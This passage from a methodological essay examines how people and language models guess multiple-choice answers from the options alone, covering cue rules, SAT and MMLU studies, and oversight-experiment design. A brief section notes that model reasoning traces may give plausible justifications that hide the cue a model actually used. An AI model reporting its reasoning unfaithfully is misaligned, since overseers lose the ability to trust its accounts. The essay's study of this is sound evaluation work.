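| Zhou and colleagues | A meaningful stem | The researchers | 340 | 25% | Roughly 33% and 50% on two kinds of question |
| Katz and colleagues | The passage | 197 college students | SAT reading items | 20% | Well above chance |
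| Powers and Wilson | The passage | 350 high-school juniors | Revised SAT reading items | 20% | Above chance, but below students who had the passages |

The WGU students were taking technology degrees and answered questions about either nursing or primary-school teaching. They rated their knowledge of these subjects at 3 and 4 out of 10 on average. Since they did about as well without the stems as with them, they were presumably right about two-thirds of the time from the options alone, which is twice the chance level. But this was a pilot with 12 people, and some of the items had obvious faults. One offered "fixed mindset", "growth mindset" and "reflective practice", where the first two are opposites, which suggests that one of them is correct. The study is decent evidence that laypeople can exploit badly written options, but hardly any evidence about the options in MMLU or GPQA.

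Of the four studies, only Zhou and colleagues' compares people with models on the same kind of item. Their 13 models averaged 54% on standalone questions and 86% on questions that a model had based on an invented textbook paragraph. The researchers themselves did much worse on both. They describe their accuracy as on par with a crude rule, picking the option that an open-weight language model gives the highest probability as a reply to the question. That rule scored about 33% on the standalone questions and about 50% on the others. This is a good reason not to assume that people can use every cue that models can. The gap may be smaller on exams that people wrote, because models wrote these questions and the models tested may well share their habits.

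The SAT students had much more information than people in a choices-only test. They could read each question, apply general knowledge, and compare several questions about the same missing passage. When Powers and Wilson asked their students how they had chosen, the students most often said they had looked for consistency with the other questions or reconstructed the passage's theme from the whole set. These strategies also worked best. Having the passage still helped, and Education Week (1994) reported that students with and without it differed by as much as 21 percentage points on some items.

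Researchers disagreed about what this meant for the SAT. Katz and colleagues found that students with higher SAT verbal scores also did better without the passages, and that the same items tended to be hard with and without them. They concluded that the reading task depended substantially on skills unrelated to understanding the passages. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, replied that the missing-passage test gives people an artificial advantage. In their data, people guessed a larger share of items correctly when they saw more questions per missing passage, because each question gave clues about the others. They also argued that people look for a coherent theme whether or not they have the passage, which would explain why the two scores are correlated.

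*The SAT Reading Task in Question* summarises earlier work in which Freedle and Kostin found that features of the passages sometimes explained more than half of the variation in item difficulty, while features of the questions explained very little. This suggests that students use the passage when they have it, but it doesn't show that they need it, and later results on the revised SAT suggest that they often don't. In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I*, students again did much better than chance without the passages, and an item analysis classed more than 60% of the items as flawed.

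The important question for an oversight experiment is whether the judge needs the missing information, because the judge is supposed to depend on the debaters or the model for it. The SAT results bear most directly on debates about reading passages, where the judges also lack the text. They apply less directly to MMLU and GPQA, whose items mostly have no passage to remove. Freedle and Kostin's result is still a useful warning for any question set in which several items share a case description or source, because people can combine clues across those items.

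### Guessing from partial knowledge

People who don't know an answer can often rule out some of the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* compares models' choices-only strategies to this kind of informed guessing by students, which Lau and colleagues studied in 2011. Some exams measure partial knowledge directly by letting students cross out the options they believe are wrong. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* used this format for medical students' paediatrics and gynaecology exams, where 95% to 98% of students showed partial knowledge on at least one question. *Robustness of Number Right Elimination Testing (NRET) Scoring Method for Multiple-Choice Items* (Lau, Hong and colleagues, 2014) evaluated a related method that gives credit for partial knowledge and penalises guessing.

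Someone who correctly rules out e distractors among n options and guesses among the rest is right with probability 1/(n − e). With four options, ruling out one distractor raises the chance of success from 25% to 33%, and ruling out two raises it to 50%. A person who mistakenly rules out the correct answer can't get the question right. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) shows that misinformation always brings the expected score below that of a person who knows nothing.

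An average score can hide the effects of both options that help participants guess and options that mislead them. Suppose a participant correctly rules out two distractors on half of a set of four-option items, and mistakenly rules out the key on the other half. They would score about 50% on the first half and 0% on the second, for an average of 25%, the same as blind guessing. Scores on individual items would reveal the difference. If an experimenter used only the first half, this participant would score about twice the chance rate without seeing the questions.

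In *Investigating Guessing Strategies and Their Success Rates*, Royal and Hedgpeth (2013) gave 63 medical-school exam items, with the stems, to 14 university staff who had no medical training. After each item, the staff said whether they had guessed at random, used a cue in the wording, drawn on partial knowledge or not guessed at all. Nearly half of the answers were random guesses, and about 24% of those guesses were right. Guesses from cues and from partial knowledge were right 45% to 49% of the time. People presumably reported using a cue mainly where they had found one, so this result doesn't mean cues would double a person's score on every item. Cues worked slightly better than partial knowledge on items that medical students found easy, and worse on harder ones, which is mildly encouraging for sets as hard as GPQA.

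### A rough ceiling for MMLU and GPQA

Human scores on complete items give a rough upper limit on what people could score from the options alone. A person who sees the stem also sees every cue in the options, so removing the stem should not raise their score unless it misled or distracted them. The crowd workers who took MMLU and the non-experts who took GPQA both scored about 34%, so with only the options they would probably have scored no more than about 10 points above chance.

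The ceiling is much higher for participants like the four who averaged 57% on MMLU without help in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. Some items could also be easy to guess even in a set with a low average score.

### How to run the test

Participants should come from the same population as the non-experts in the planned experiment, with the same recruitment channel, the same education requirements and the same exclusions for people who know the subject too well. They should be different individuals, because anyone who has already studied the options has an advantage in the real task. Royal and Hedgpeth required at least a bachelor's degree and no training in the physical, life or health sciences. A self-rating of subject knowledge, like the one WGU Labs used, is easy to collect and lets the experimenter check whether partial knowledge explains the scores.

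Participants need to know that the question is missing on purpose and that one option is correct. They should have to answer every item. Yang cites research in which low-scoring TOEFL candidates from some language groups tended to leave items blank, although the test didn't penalise guessing. Participants should also get a bonus for each correct answer. Without one, the quickest way to finish is to click at random, and a score at chance might only mean that people didn't try.

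The bonus also gives people a reason to cheat. Pasting four MMLU options into a search engine may bring up the full question and its answer. Showing the options as images makes this harder, and the experimenter can ask participants afterwards whether they looked anything up, while promising that their reply won't affect payment. None of the WGU students reported doing so. If participants in the planned experiment will have web access, it is worth doing a separate run that allows searching, but its results will reflect how easily people can find the question as well as how easily they can guess the answer.

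Each person should see an item in only one condition, since someone who has read the stem can't forget it. With 100 items, half the participants get items 1–50 complete and items 51–100 without stems, and the other half get the reverse. Every item then has a score in both conditions. WGU Labs also varied which condition came first and shuffled the items and their options. The order of the conditions matters because people who start with complete items may learn the style of the set before they have to guess. Items that share a source should be kept apart, unless participants in the planned experiment will see them together.

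After each answer, the participant gives a reason and can't then change the answer. Royal and Hedgpeth's four categories are a good start for recording these reasons, with an added option for having seen the item before and a box for what the person thinks the question was. *Test-Time Reasoners* sorted models' written reasoning into recalling facts, ruling out false options, noticing patterns among the options, guessing the question and using superficial cues. Coding people's reasons the same way would allow a direct comparison with the models. Asking for reasons may make people think harder, so it is safer to ask only a random half of the participants and check whether the two halves score differently.

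### Allowing for differences between people and items

Suppose 80 people each answer 50 of the 100 items without stems, and 28% of the resulting 4,000 answers are correct. If all 4,000 were independent, the standard error would be 0.7 points, and a score 3 points above chance would be very unlikely to be luck. But answers from the same person tend to resemble each other, and so do answers to the same item. If everyone answers equally many items and every item gets equally many answers, the squared standard error is approximately

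$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_i^2}{I}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{N}.$$

P, I and N are the numbers of people, items and answers. The standard deviation of true accuracy is σ_p across people and σ_i across items, and σ_e² is the remaining variance of a single answer. If the standard deviation is 8 points across people and 20 points across items, the standard error is about 2.3 points. The score is then 1.3 standard errors above chance, which is weak evidence of a leak.

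Most of that uncertainty comes from the items. Doubling the number of participants would reduce the standard error only to 2.1 points, whereas spreading the same 4,000 answers over 200 items would reduce it to 1.8. This applies when the items are a sample from a larger set. If the planned experiment will use exactly these 100 items, the experimenter can leave out the item term, because the result doesn't need to generalize to other items. The standard error is then 1.1 points, and 28% is fairly strong evidence that people like these can beat chance on these items.

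A mixed-effects logistic regression handles the whole design at once. It models the log-odds that person p answers item i correctly as

$$\beta_0+\beta_1 S_{pi}+u_p+v_i+w_i S_{pi},$$

where S is 1 if the person saw the stem and 0 if not. The terms u and v allow for abler people and easier items, and w allows the stem to help more on some items than on others. To get a choices-only accuracy from the fitted model, the experimenter sets S to 0 and averages the predicted probabilities over people and items. Converting β₀ alone into a percentage gives the accuracy of a typical person on a typical item, which can be well below the average if a few items are very easy to guess.

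## Which features of the options give the answer away

A choices-only score shows that the options contain information about the key, but not which features carry it. Test writers tend to leave the same few cues, and an experimenter can turn each of them into a rule for guessing without the stem:

| Cue | Rule |
|---|---|
| Greater length | Pick the option with the most words |
| Greater detail or hedging | Pick the option with the most numbers, conditions and words such as "may" or "usually" |
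| Absolute words | Cross out options with "always", "never", "only" or "all", and guess among the rest |
| Odd one out | Pick the option least similar to the others |
| Convergence | Pick the option that shares the most elements with the others |
| Mismatched form or units | Pick the option whose grammar, format or unit differs from the rest |
| Different authors | Train a classifier on other items to recognise the style of keys, and pick the option it rates highest |

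When a rule leaves several options tied, the experimenter gives it the credit that a random guess among them would earn. How often a rule singles out one option is also worth reporting, because a rule that is always right but applies to only 4% of four-option items raises the total score by three percentage points.

### Length, detail and absolute words

The correct option is often longer than the distractors because the writer adds the conditions under which it is true. A reviewer may object if those conditions are missing, but has no reason to object that a distractor is false.

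Chandak and colleagues give an extreme example from MMLU-Pro, which their trained probe answered correctly. The question is which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria. The key lists six: the nuclear membrane, histones, the mitotic spindle, Golgi bodies, mitochondria and the endoplasmic reticulum. Each of the nine distractors lists exactly three, so the key stands out even to someone who knows no biology.

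The same cue is common in at least one set that experts wrote. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) examined WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The longest option was correct in 42% of the questions, making it 2.2 times as likely to be correct as any other single option. Options such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B" were also correct most of the time. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, tended to choose "All of the above" even when it was listed first. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed the WMDP-Bio questions that models could guess from the options, which left 868.

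The correct answer can also tend to be the shorter one. HaluEval QA tests whether models can recognise made-up answers. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging by the Cover* that its false answers average 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3. An experimenter who tried only the longest-option rule would see a score far below chance and might conclude that length doesn't give the answer away, so it makes sense to run the shortest-option rule as well.

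Hedging gives away the correct answer for much the same reason as length does. A statement that something "may" happen is hard to prove wrong, so a careful writer puts "may" in the true options. The US National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME, 2003) warns in its item-writing guide about an item in which three options contain "may", which lets a test-wise examinee infer that all three are true. Absolute words such as "never" and "only" tend to appear in the distractors instead, because the easiest way to make a true statement false is to overstate it. A list of these words needs some care, though, because "all" and "only" are often part of a correct answer in mathematics and law.

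### Odd one out and convergence

These two rules give opposite advice. Which of them works depends on how the writer came up with the distractors.

Convergence appears when the writer starts from the key and changes one part of it at a time. Suppose an item asks what causes the rising phase of a nerve impulse, and the options are:

(A) sodium flowing in
(B) sodium flowing out
(C) potassium flowing in
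(D) calcium flowing in

The convergence rule scores each option by adding up how often its parts occur across the four options. "Sodium" occurs twice, "potassium" and "calcium" once each, "in" three times and "out" once. Option A scores 2 + 3 = 5, C and D score 4, and B scores 3. The convergence rule therefore selects A, which is the key, while the odd-one-out rule selects B.

The odd one out is more likely to be the key when the distractors resemble each other for a reason unrelated to the key. The writer may have reworded one misconception several times, as happened in the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* explains that many of the reference answers were paraphrases of each other because they were written for grading free-form answers.

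The writer may also have drawn the distractors from a single category. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* gives the example of a school science test question about what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown only these options, chose the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer. This time the model chose the glass bottle as the outlier and got the item wrong.

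As a rough guide, convergence (picking the option that shares the most parts with the others) works better when each option combines several parts, such as a drug and a dose, and picking the odd one out works better when each option is a single thing or a whole statement. For some items, neither rule helps. If the options are sodium in, sodium out, potassium in and potassium out, every part occurs exactly twice, so no option stands out.

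When a set mixes both kinds of item, each rule's gains on one kind can cancel its losses on the other and hide both cues. The experimenter should therefore sort the items by type, without looking at the correct answers, and score the rules on each type separately.

### Mismatched form or units

Chandak and colleagues' other MMLU-Pro example asks for the total change in entropy when a sample of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Nine options are decimals with units, such as "2.3 J/K", while the key is "0", with no unit. Zero is correct because a reversible process leaves the total entropy of the gas and its surroundings unchanged. The formats probably differ because the key came from a textbook and the distractors were added later, all in one format. Changing the key to "0 J/K" would supply the missing unit, but zero would still stand out among nine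 decimals.

A model may not use a cue like this. When Gemma 3 27B was given the full item, it calculated the entropy change of the gas alone, got 2.88 J/K, and chose the closest option, 3.2 J/K, instead of the one that looked different.

Question writers usually check that the key follows grammatically from the stem, but they check the distractors less carefully. A mismatch with the stem is therefore a reason to reject an option, even though a mismatch with the other options may be a reason to choose it.

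### How often item writers break the rules

In the broadest survey, *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues had language models check items from 12 benchmarks against 19 item-writing rules from education research. On average, an MMLU item broke 12% of the rules and a HellaSwag item broke 42%. The models flagged 52% of HellaSwag items for options of unequal length or detail, and 68% for grammatical inconsistency. Only in TruthfulQA did they find widespread convergence cues, where the right option is the one that shares the most with the others. TruthfulQA is also the best-known case of the odd one out being right, so either the two patterns occur in different items or the models confused them.

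Exams written by educators look better. In *BenchMarker*, people checked university exam items against individual rules and found a violation in only about 7% of 4,123 checks.

These figures are a poor measure of how much a set's options give away the answers. Many of the 19 rules are about clear wording, and an unclear item is harder for everyone. Ten models averaged 75% on items that broke two or more rules and 83% on the rest. The models that checked items for violations also agreed only moderately with human annotators. A count of violations can suggest which cues to test for, but the one-rule scores are better evidence of whether those cues help anyone guess.

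### Why machine-written distractors can add cues

When the key and the distractors have different authors, as in HellaSwag, a guesser can use differences in writing style and ignore what the options mean. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for MMLU-Pro, where a ten-option item inherited from MMLU has six distractors written by GPT-4-Turbo. A guesser who could perfectly recognise the model's writing would be left with four options, raising the chance of a correct blind guess from 10% to 25%. If the guesser then did as well on those four as Chandak and colleagues' trained probe did on MMLU, the score would be 39%. The probe scored 41% on MMLU-Pro. The match may be a coincidence, because MMLU-Pro dropped many MMLU items and added problems from elsewhere, but a difference in style could be big enough to explain the result. Items that began as open problems with a worked answer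 are even more vulnerable, because the key may be the only option that the model didn't write.

*BenchMarker* flagged shortcuts in about 12% of items in both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. This result is compatible with the other one, though they seem to disagree, because *BenchMarker* used prompted models, which had no chance to learn what correct answers in MMLU-Pro look like. Lucky guesses also inflate the MMLU figure more than the MMLU-Pro figure, because MMLU has fewer options.

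Options can also give the answer away when a model writes the whole item. YourBench generates whole items, including the keys, from a document. Chandak and colleagues trained their probe on its imitation of MMLU and got 61%, compared with 39% on the original, possibly because the model can take the key from the document but has to invent the distractors, and invented text reads differently.

Models also write some distractors that are implausible, which can help a guesser, and some that are correct, which can mislead one. According to *BenchMarker*, the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. In one item the key is "zero" and a machine-written distractor is "does not change", which means the same thing. A test-wise guesser who assumes that only one option can be right would rule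 out both, including the key.

People will probably benefit less than trained models from differences in authorship, unless the experimenter tells them after each item which option was correct.

### Judging one option at a time

Some cues, such as the word "never", are visible in a single option, while others appear only when the options are compared. Balepur and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two kinds by showing models one option at a time, without the stem, and asking whether it was true or false. About half of the solved examples in the prompt were correct answers and the rest were distractors.

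Four true-or-false answers are not directly comparable with one choice among four, so the researchers converted them. If T is the set of options that the model called true, the score for an item is

$$
\text{score}=\begin{cases}
1/4 & \text{if } T \text{ is empty}\\
0 & \text{if } T \text{ is not empty and the key is not in } T\\
1/|T| & \text{if the key is in } T.
\end{cases}
$$

A model that marks two options true, one of them the key, scores 0.5, its chance of being right if it guessed between them. A model that ignores the text averages 25% however often it marks options true, so the baseline is the same as in the ordinary choices-only test.

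On ARC and MMLU, LLaMA-2, Mixtral and Phi-2 all scored lower when they judged options one at a time than when they saw all four together. (The researchers left out Falcon because its accuracy was very low.) The same was true of LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it even did better with all four endings and no description than with the description and one ending at a time. Mixtral and Phi-2 scored higher on HellaSwag when they judged the endings one at a time.

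Balepur and colleagues concluded that how models rate each option on its own cannot fully explain choices-only success, and that models also use relationships among the options. This seems right for ARC and MMLU, but the comparison among options may be simple.

Picking the longest option also requires seeing all of them. The true-or-false format loses information too. A model that assigns one option a 40% probability of being right and the others 20% each will label all four false and score 0.25, although it would have picked the 40% option from a list. A fairer test would ask for a probability for each option separately and take the highest.

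The HellaSwag results for Mixtral and Phi-2 fit the idea that human and machine writing differ in ways visible in a single option. The researchers also suggest that these models may have performed poorly with four long endings in one prompt.

### Tracing a score to particular cues

An experimenter can find which cues produce a choices-only score in three steps: score each rule on its own, fit a regression on all the cues together, then edit the options to remove one cue and test again. A small invented example shows why the first step isn't enough on its own.

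Suppose a set has 200 four-option items. Every item has one longest option and one hedged option, and in 120 of the items these are the same option. The keys are distributed as follows:

| Items | Key is the longest option | Key is the hedged option | Key is one of the plain options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 where one option is both longest and hedged | 48 | the same 48 | 72 (24 for each of three) |
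| 80 where they are different options | 32 | 16 | 32 (16 for each of two) |

The longest-option rule gets 48 + 32 = 80 items right (40%), and the hedging rule gets 48 + 16 = 64 right (32%). Both beat chance, but the hedging rule does so only because hedged options tend to be long. In the 80 items where the rules disagree, the hedged option is the key 20% of the time, as often as each option that is neither hedged nor longest.

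A conditional logit regression makes the same comparison for any number of cues. It models the probability that option j is the key as

$$
P(j)=\frac{\exp(\beta_L L_j+\beta_H H_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\beta_L L_k+\beta_H H_k)},
$$

where L is 1 for the longest option and 0 for the others, and H does the same for hedging. Here the best fit is $e^{\beta_L}=2$ and $e^{\beta_H}=1$. Being longest doubles an option's odds relative to a plain option, and being hedged does nothing. The formula then gives the longest option a probability of 2/(2 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 40% in both rows, which matches the table. With only 80 items to separate the cues, the 20% figure for hedging has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so a real study would need more items.

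This regression shows which cues exist in the set. Fitting the same equation to the options that a guesser picked shows which cues the guesser uses. These cues can differ, because a guesser may overlook a useful cue or rely on a useless one. *Test-Time Reasoners* did a related analysis of models' written reasoning and found that relying on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number, predicted wrong answers.

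Namjoo and colleagues fitted a simpler regression to the two-option version of TruthfulQA, classifying each answer separately as true or false. They used six features: the number of negations, whether the answer opens with a negation, hedging, word count, average word length and variety of vocabulary. The regression was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Leaving out the number of negations lowered this to 62.5%, while leaving out hedging or word count lowered it by less than one percentage point.

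Leaving out the opening-negation feature changed nothing, although the *Judging by the Cover* project page reports that 25% of true answers open with a negation and only 6% of false ones do. The number of negations already contains most of that information. Removing one feature at a time therefore understates the effect of overlapping cues, so it is better to also remove related features together. A general checklist would probably miss negation. It works as a cue on TruthfulQA because the questions are about common misconceptions, so the true answer is often "no".

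Other question sets may contain cues not listed here. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) investigates whether correct answers tend to be better-known concepts than distractors, as when Paris is the correct answer and Tallinn and Antananarivo are the distractors.

### Editing one cue and testing again

Editing the options gives stronger evidence than a regression because it changes the cue directly, whereas a regression can't rule out that some unmeasured feature gives the answer away. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length* (2025) uses GPT-4o to lengthen either the key or one distractor with text that doesn't help answer the question. "Paris", for example, becomes "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". If a model favors longer options, lengthening the key should raise its accuracy and lengthening a distractor should lower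 it.

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) applied this idea to models that answer questions about images. On a bird-recognition test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 43.2 points higher when the key was longer than the distractors than when it was shorter. The gap was 15.5 points for GPT-4o and 12.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models seem to depend less on length when they have the question and the image, but they still depend on it somewhat.

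Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, edited medical items that came with images. They chose items with a visible cue, had GPT-5.4 rewrite the options to remove it, and ran 17 model configurations 20 times on each version:

| Cue removed | Pairs of items | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The key is the longest or most specific option | 306 | −6.58 |
| Only the key names a location, direction, range or threshold | 101 | −4.77 |
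| Distractors contain absolute or conspicuous wording | 101 | −3.50 |

The researchers measured these effects on items they had selected for the cue, so the effect on a whole benchmark would be smaller. The models were also given the full items. Without the stem and image, they would have had less other information to use, and the cues might have mattered more.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that after they edited a distractor's length, models chose it 9.47 points more often and the untouched distractors 2.87 points less often. If accuracy had dropped only because the rewriting made the items harder, the errors would have spread over all the distractors, so this is good evidence that the edited option itself drew the answers. It doesn't prove that length was the reason, because a longer distractor may also be more plausible. A useful control is to reword a distractor without changing its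 length and see whether accuracy falls by as much.

For an oversight experiment, the experimenter should run the edited items without their stems. Suppose a probe scores 41% on the 200 items in the invented example, and 31% after an editor makes the options equally long. Length then accounts for about 10 of the 16 points above chance. The other six may come partly from unlisted cues and partly from the probe inferring the question.

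## Telling a shortcut from a correctly inferred question

A model that sees only the options can sometimes infer the missing question and then answer it. Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw in the question set. For an oversight experiment, the difference between inferring the question and using a shortcut, such as picking the longest option, is important because only the first approach requires the model to know the subject.

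### The disagreement

Chandak and colleagues treat choices-only accuracy above chance as a defect of the multiple-choice format. An open question requires people to produce a correct answer out of everything they could write, while a multiple-choice question only requires them to separate one correct text from a few wrong ones. A trained probe can do much of this without seeing the question, and the argument holds regardless of how the probe does it.

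Balepur and colleagues argued in 2024 that a model may reconstruct the question from the choices and answer it, which takes more skill than exploiting a superficial cue. They drew on a study of natural language inference, *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022). Srikanth and Rudinger took examples that a model could label correctly from part of the input, and edited the rest so that the correct label changed. Models that saw the whole input often changed their answers too, so they were using the context even where they could have done without it. However, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) found in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that models trained on full inputs may still rely on one part, depending on the task and the data.

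Chandak and colleagues and Balepur and colleagues disagree less than they appear to. The former accept that a model doesn't necessarily use shortcuts when it has the stem, and the latter accept that inferring the question can't explain all choices-only accuracy. It is still unclear how much of that accuracy inferring the question does explain.

### Asking a model to write the missing question

Balepur and colleagues split the task into two steps. The model first saw the options and wrote a question to go with them. It then used its own question and the options to pick an answer. As a control, the researchers swapped the model's question for a random one from the same test.

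Models did better with their own question than with a random one in 11 of 12 pairings of model and question set, so their own question was of some use to them, although a random question could also have misled them. On ARC and MMLU, the two-step method scored about the same as answering directly. We would expect this if models already infer the question when they answer directly, but also if writing a question adds nothing.

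To distinguish these explanations, the researchers checked whether the two methods succeeded on the same items. They measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The average kappa was 0.32, and on MMLU it was only 0.15 to 0.25. Even this modest overlap may come partly from items with strong cues, which a model would get right with either method.

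The researchers then read the questions that LLaMA-2 had written for 100 ARC items, 50 of which it went on to answer correctly. None of the questions written for the items it got wrong had the same meaning as the original. Of the questions written for the items it got right, 43 had an answer among the options, and 42% of those 43 had the same meaning as the original. LLaMA-2 had therefore recovered the question for about 18 of its 50 correct answers. The other 32 need a different explanation, and some were presumably lucky guesses.

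In a sample of 100 cases, a person with access to Google tried to answer the questions that LLaMA-2 had inferred from the answer choices. They always found the right option when the inferred question matched the original, and scored 29.3% when it was answerable but different. With so few cases, the difference from the 25% expected from guessing could easily be luck.

### What stronger models write while they guess

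*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* repeated the comparison with newer models and used their reasoning traces, the text that a model writes before it answers. The researchers sorted 180 choices-only traces on ARC by strategy, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B, and did the same for MMLU. One researcher developed the categories, and a second labelled 20 of the traces independently and agreed on 93%. Where a trace included a guess at the question, they compared it with the original:

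| Outcome of the guess | Inferred question matched, ARC | Inferred question matched, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option | 83% | 77% |
| Wrong option | 9% | 13% |

These percentages show how often a model's question matched, given whether its answer was right. It is more informative to calculate how often a model was right when its question matched. If half of the guesses were right, models with a matching question chose the correct option about 90% of the time on ARC and 86% on MMLU. Without a match, they did so 16% and 21% of the time, slightly below chance, so all of the above-chance success in these traces came with a matching question.

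In a regression, trying to infer the question was not linked to choosing the right option on either question set. On MMLU, no strategy predicted success or failure. This is compatible with the table, because a model's guess about the question can lead it towards the right option or away from it, depending on whether the guess is correct.

All of this depends on whether the traces describe how the models really chose. The researchers ran three checks:

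- They compared each model's answers with and without reasoning. The models kept the same answer far more often than chance would predict.
- They asked GPT-5 to work out from a trace which option the model had picked, and it was right more than 90% of the time.
- They altered the options of 42 ARC items that the models had answered correctly, for example by duplicating the key or by replacing an option with "banana". The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

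The traces passed, but the checks are fairly easy. A model could pick an option because of its length, write a plausible justification, and still pass the first two checks. The third comes closer to testing whether traces report the cues a model used, but a stray banana is hard to overlook. A slight difference in length might influence a model without appearing in its reasoning. The researchers treat the traces as "soft evidence", which seems right. A better check would be to lengthen one distractor by a few words and see whether models that switch to it mention its length.

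The same models' traces on full items suggest that shortcuts are less of a concern for ordinary test scores. When shown the stem, models still recalled facts and ruled out options, but they usually made superficial remarks only after solving the problem. For instance, after solving a question about a turtle, one model added that some of the speeds were implausibly fast.

### BenchMarker's rule

Balepur and colleagues automated this distinction in *BenchMarker*. The three models in its majority vote each pick an option without seeing the stem, then guess the question. A judge model compares that guess with the real question. *BenchMarker* flags an item as having a shortcut only if the models pick the correct option and their guessed question doesn't match the real one.

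The match can be loose. The judge also accepts a question if someone who knew the answer to it could probably answer the original.

*BenchMarker* validated its judge, GPT-5, by having people compare the inferred and original questions for 271 items. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 82% of them (kappa 0.61), while labelling every item "not flawed" would have agreed on 64%. Two human annotators agreed on 84% of a smaller sample, so GPT-5 is about as reliable here as a second person. But the annotators judged only whether two questions meant the same thing. Nobody checked whether the flagged items contained a usable cue or whether the others lacked one.

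The rule greatly affects the results. The table shows the share of items that the models guessed from the options, the share that *BenchMarker* then flagged, and the share it found on the web.

| Question set | Guessed from the options | Flagged as a shortcut | Found online |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 88% | 20% | 5% |
| HellaSwag | 84% | 14% | 0% |
| TruthfulQA | 83% | 6% | 47% |
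| ARC | 55% | 6% | 38% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 52% | 23% | 0% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 51% | 21% | 4% |
| MMLU | 49% | 9% | 45% |
| SAT mathematics | 38% | 21% | 24% |
| SuperGPQA | 27% | 10% | 6% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 22% | 20% | 17% |
| CommonsenseQA | 14% | 4% | 6% |
| QASC (school science) | 13% | 4% | 6% |

(The 12% figure for MMLU in the discussion of machine-written distractors is the rate with GPT-5 alone.) In AQuA the two shares are almost equal, probably because it is hard to infer an algebra problem from a list of numbers.

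Balepur and colleagues conclude that raw choices-only accuracy overestimates how common shortcuts are. That is probably true, but the flagged share is not a good estimate either, because it includes lucky guesses. Suppose three models guess independently on a four-option set without any cues. At least two of them will be right on about 16% of the items:

$$3\times 0.25^2\times 0.75+0.25^3\approx 0.16.$$

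Their inferred questions would rarely match, so *BenchMarker* would flag most of these items although nothing is wrong with them. On MMLU, about 40% of the items are guessable but not flagged. Lucky guesses on the other 60% would produce a flagged share of about 9%, the same as *BenchMarker* reports. With SuperGPQA's ten options, independent guesses would produce only 2% to 3%, so its 10% is more worrying than MMLU's 9%. But models tend to make similar guesses, and if all three always picked the same option, luck could account for about 8 of SuperGPQA's 10 percentage points.

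### Did the question come before the answer?

A more serious problem is that a model can choose an option first and invent a question for it afterwards. If that option is the key, the invented question has a good chance of matching the original, because the key answers the original question. Matches would then be more common among correct answers than wrong ones, even if the model never used the invented question to choose an option.

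*Test-Time Reasoners* presents one Gemini trace as an example of question inference. The options were oil, coal, trees and aluminum. Gemini first looked for the odd one out and found two candidates: trees, the only renewable resource, and aluminum, the only metal. It then generated a question for each and picked trees because a question about renewable resources seemed more common. Gemini did infer a question, but the odd-one-out cue had already eliminated half of the options.

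*BenchMarker* is especially open to this objection because it prompts for the answer before the question. TruthfulQA is a likely example. Its flagged share is only 6%, although Namjoo and colleagues found clear cues in the two-option version using regression. If four options all describe what happens to someone who swallows chewing gum, anyone can name the question, even if they didn't need it to choose an option.

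In the 2024 experiment, LLaMA-2 had to write its question before answering, so the question is less likely to have been written to fit an answer already chosen. The option it was going to choose may still have influenced the question. When the model answered correctly, its question also matched the original less often than in the other experiments, but this may be because LLaMA-2 is a weaker model.

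In a further test, an experimenter marks the correct option, shows a model all the options and asks it to write the question. If these questions match the originals about 80% of the time, the high match rates among correct answers are almost no evidence of how the models chose. The experimenter can also mark a random distractor in other items and measure how far the match rate falls.

The second test replaces the key with another correct answer to the same question. A model that had inferred the question should pick the new key, while one that relied on the old key standing out should not. *Test-Time Reasoners* did this by swapping the car engine for a gas stove. The result needs careful interpretation because a new option can also change which question seems likely. It is still better evidence than the model's reasoning trace, which may not reflect how the model chose its answer.

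### Could the models have seen the questions?

A model trained on an item might recognise its options and recall roughly what the question was. Balepur and colleagues and *Test-Time Reasoners* both report that no inferred question repeated the original word for word. This makes verbatim recall unlikely, but a model can also remember the gist and rephrase it.

ARC and MMLU are poorly suited to ruling out memory of published items, because *BenchMarker* found 38% and 45% of their items online, respectively. Its search probably missed some, since human annotators using ordinary search engines found items that it hadn't. On SuperGPQA it found only 6% online, yet the models still guessed 27% of the items and *BenchMarker* flagged only 10%. Memory of published items therefore probably isn't the whole explanation, but this evidence is weak because a model may have trained on the dataset itself,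 which a web search for a single item can miss.

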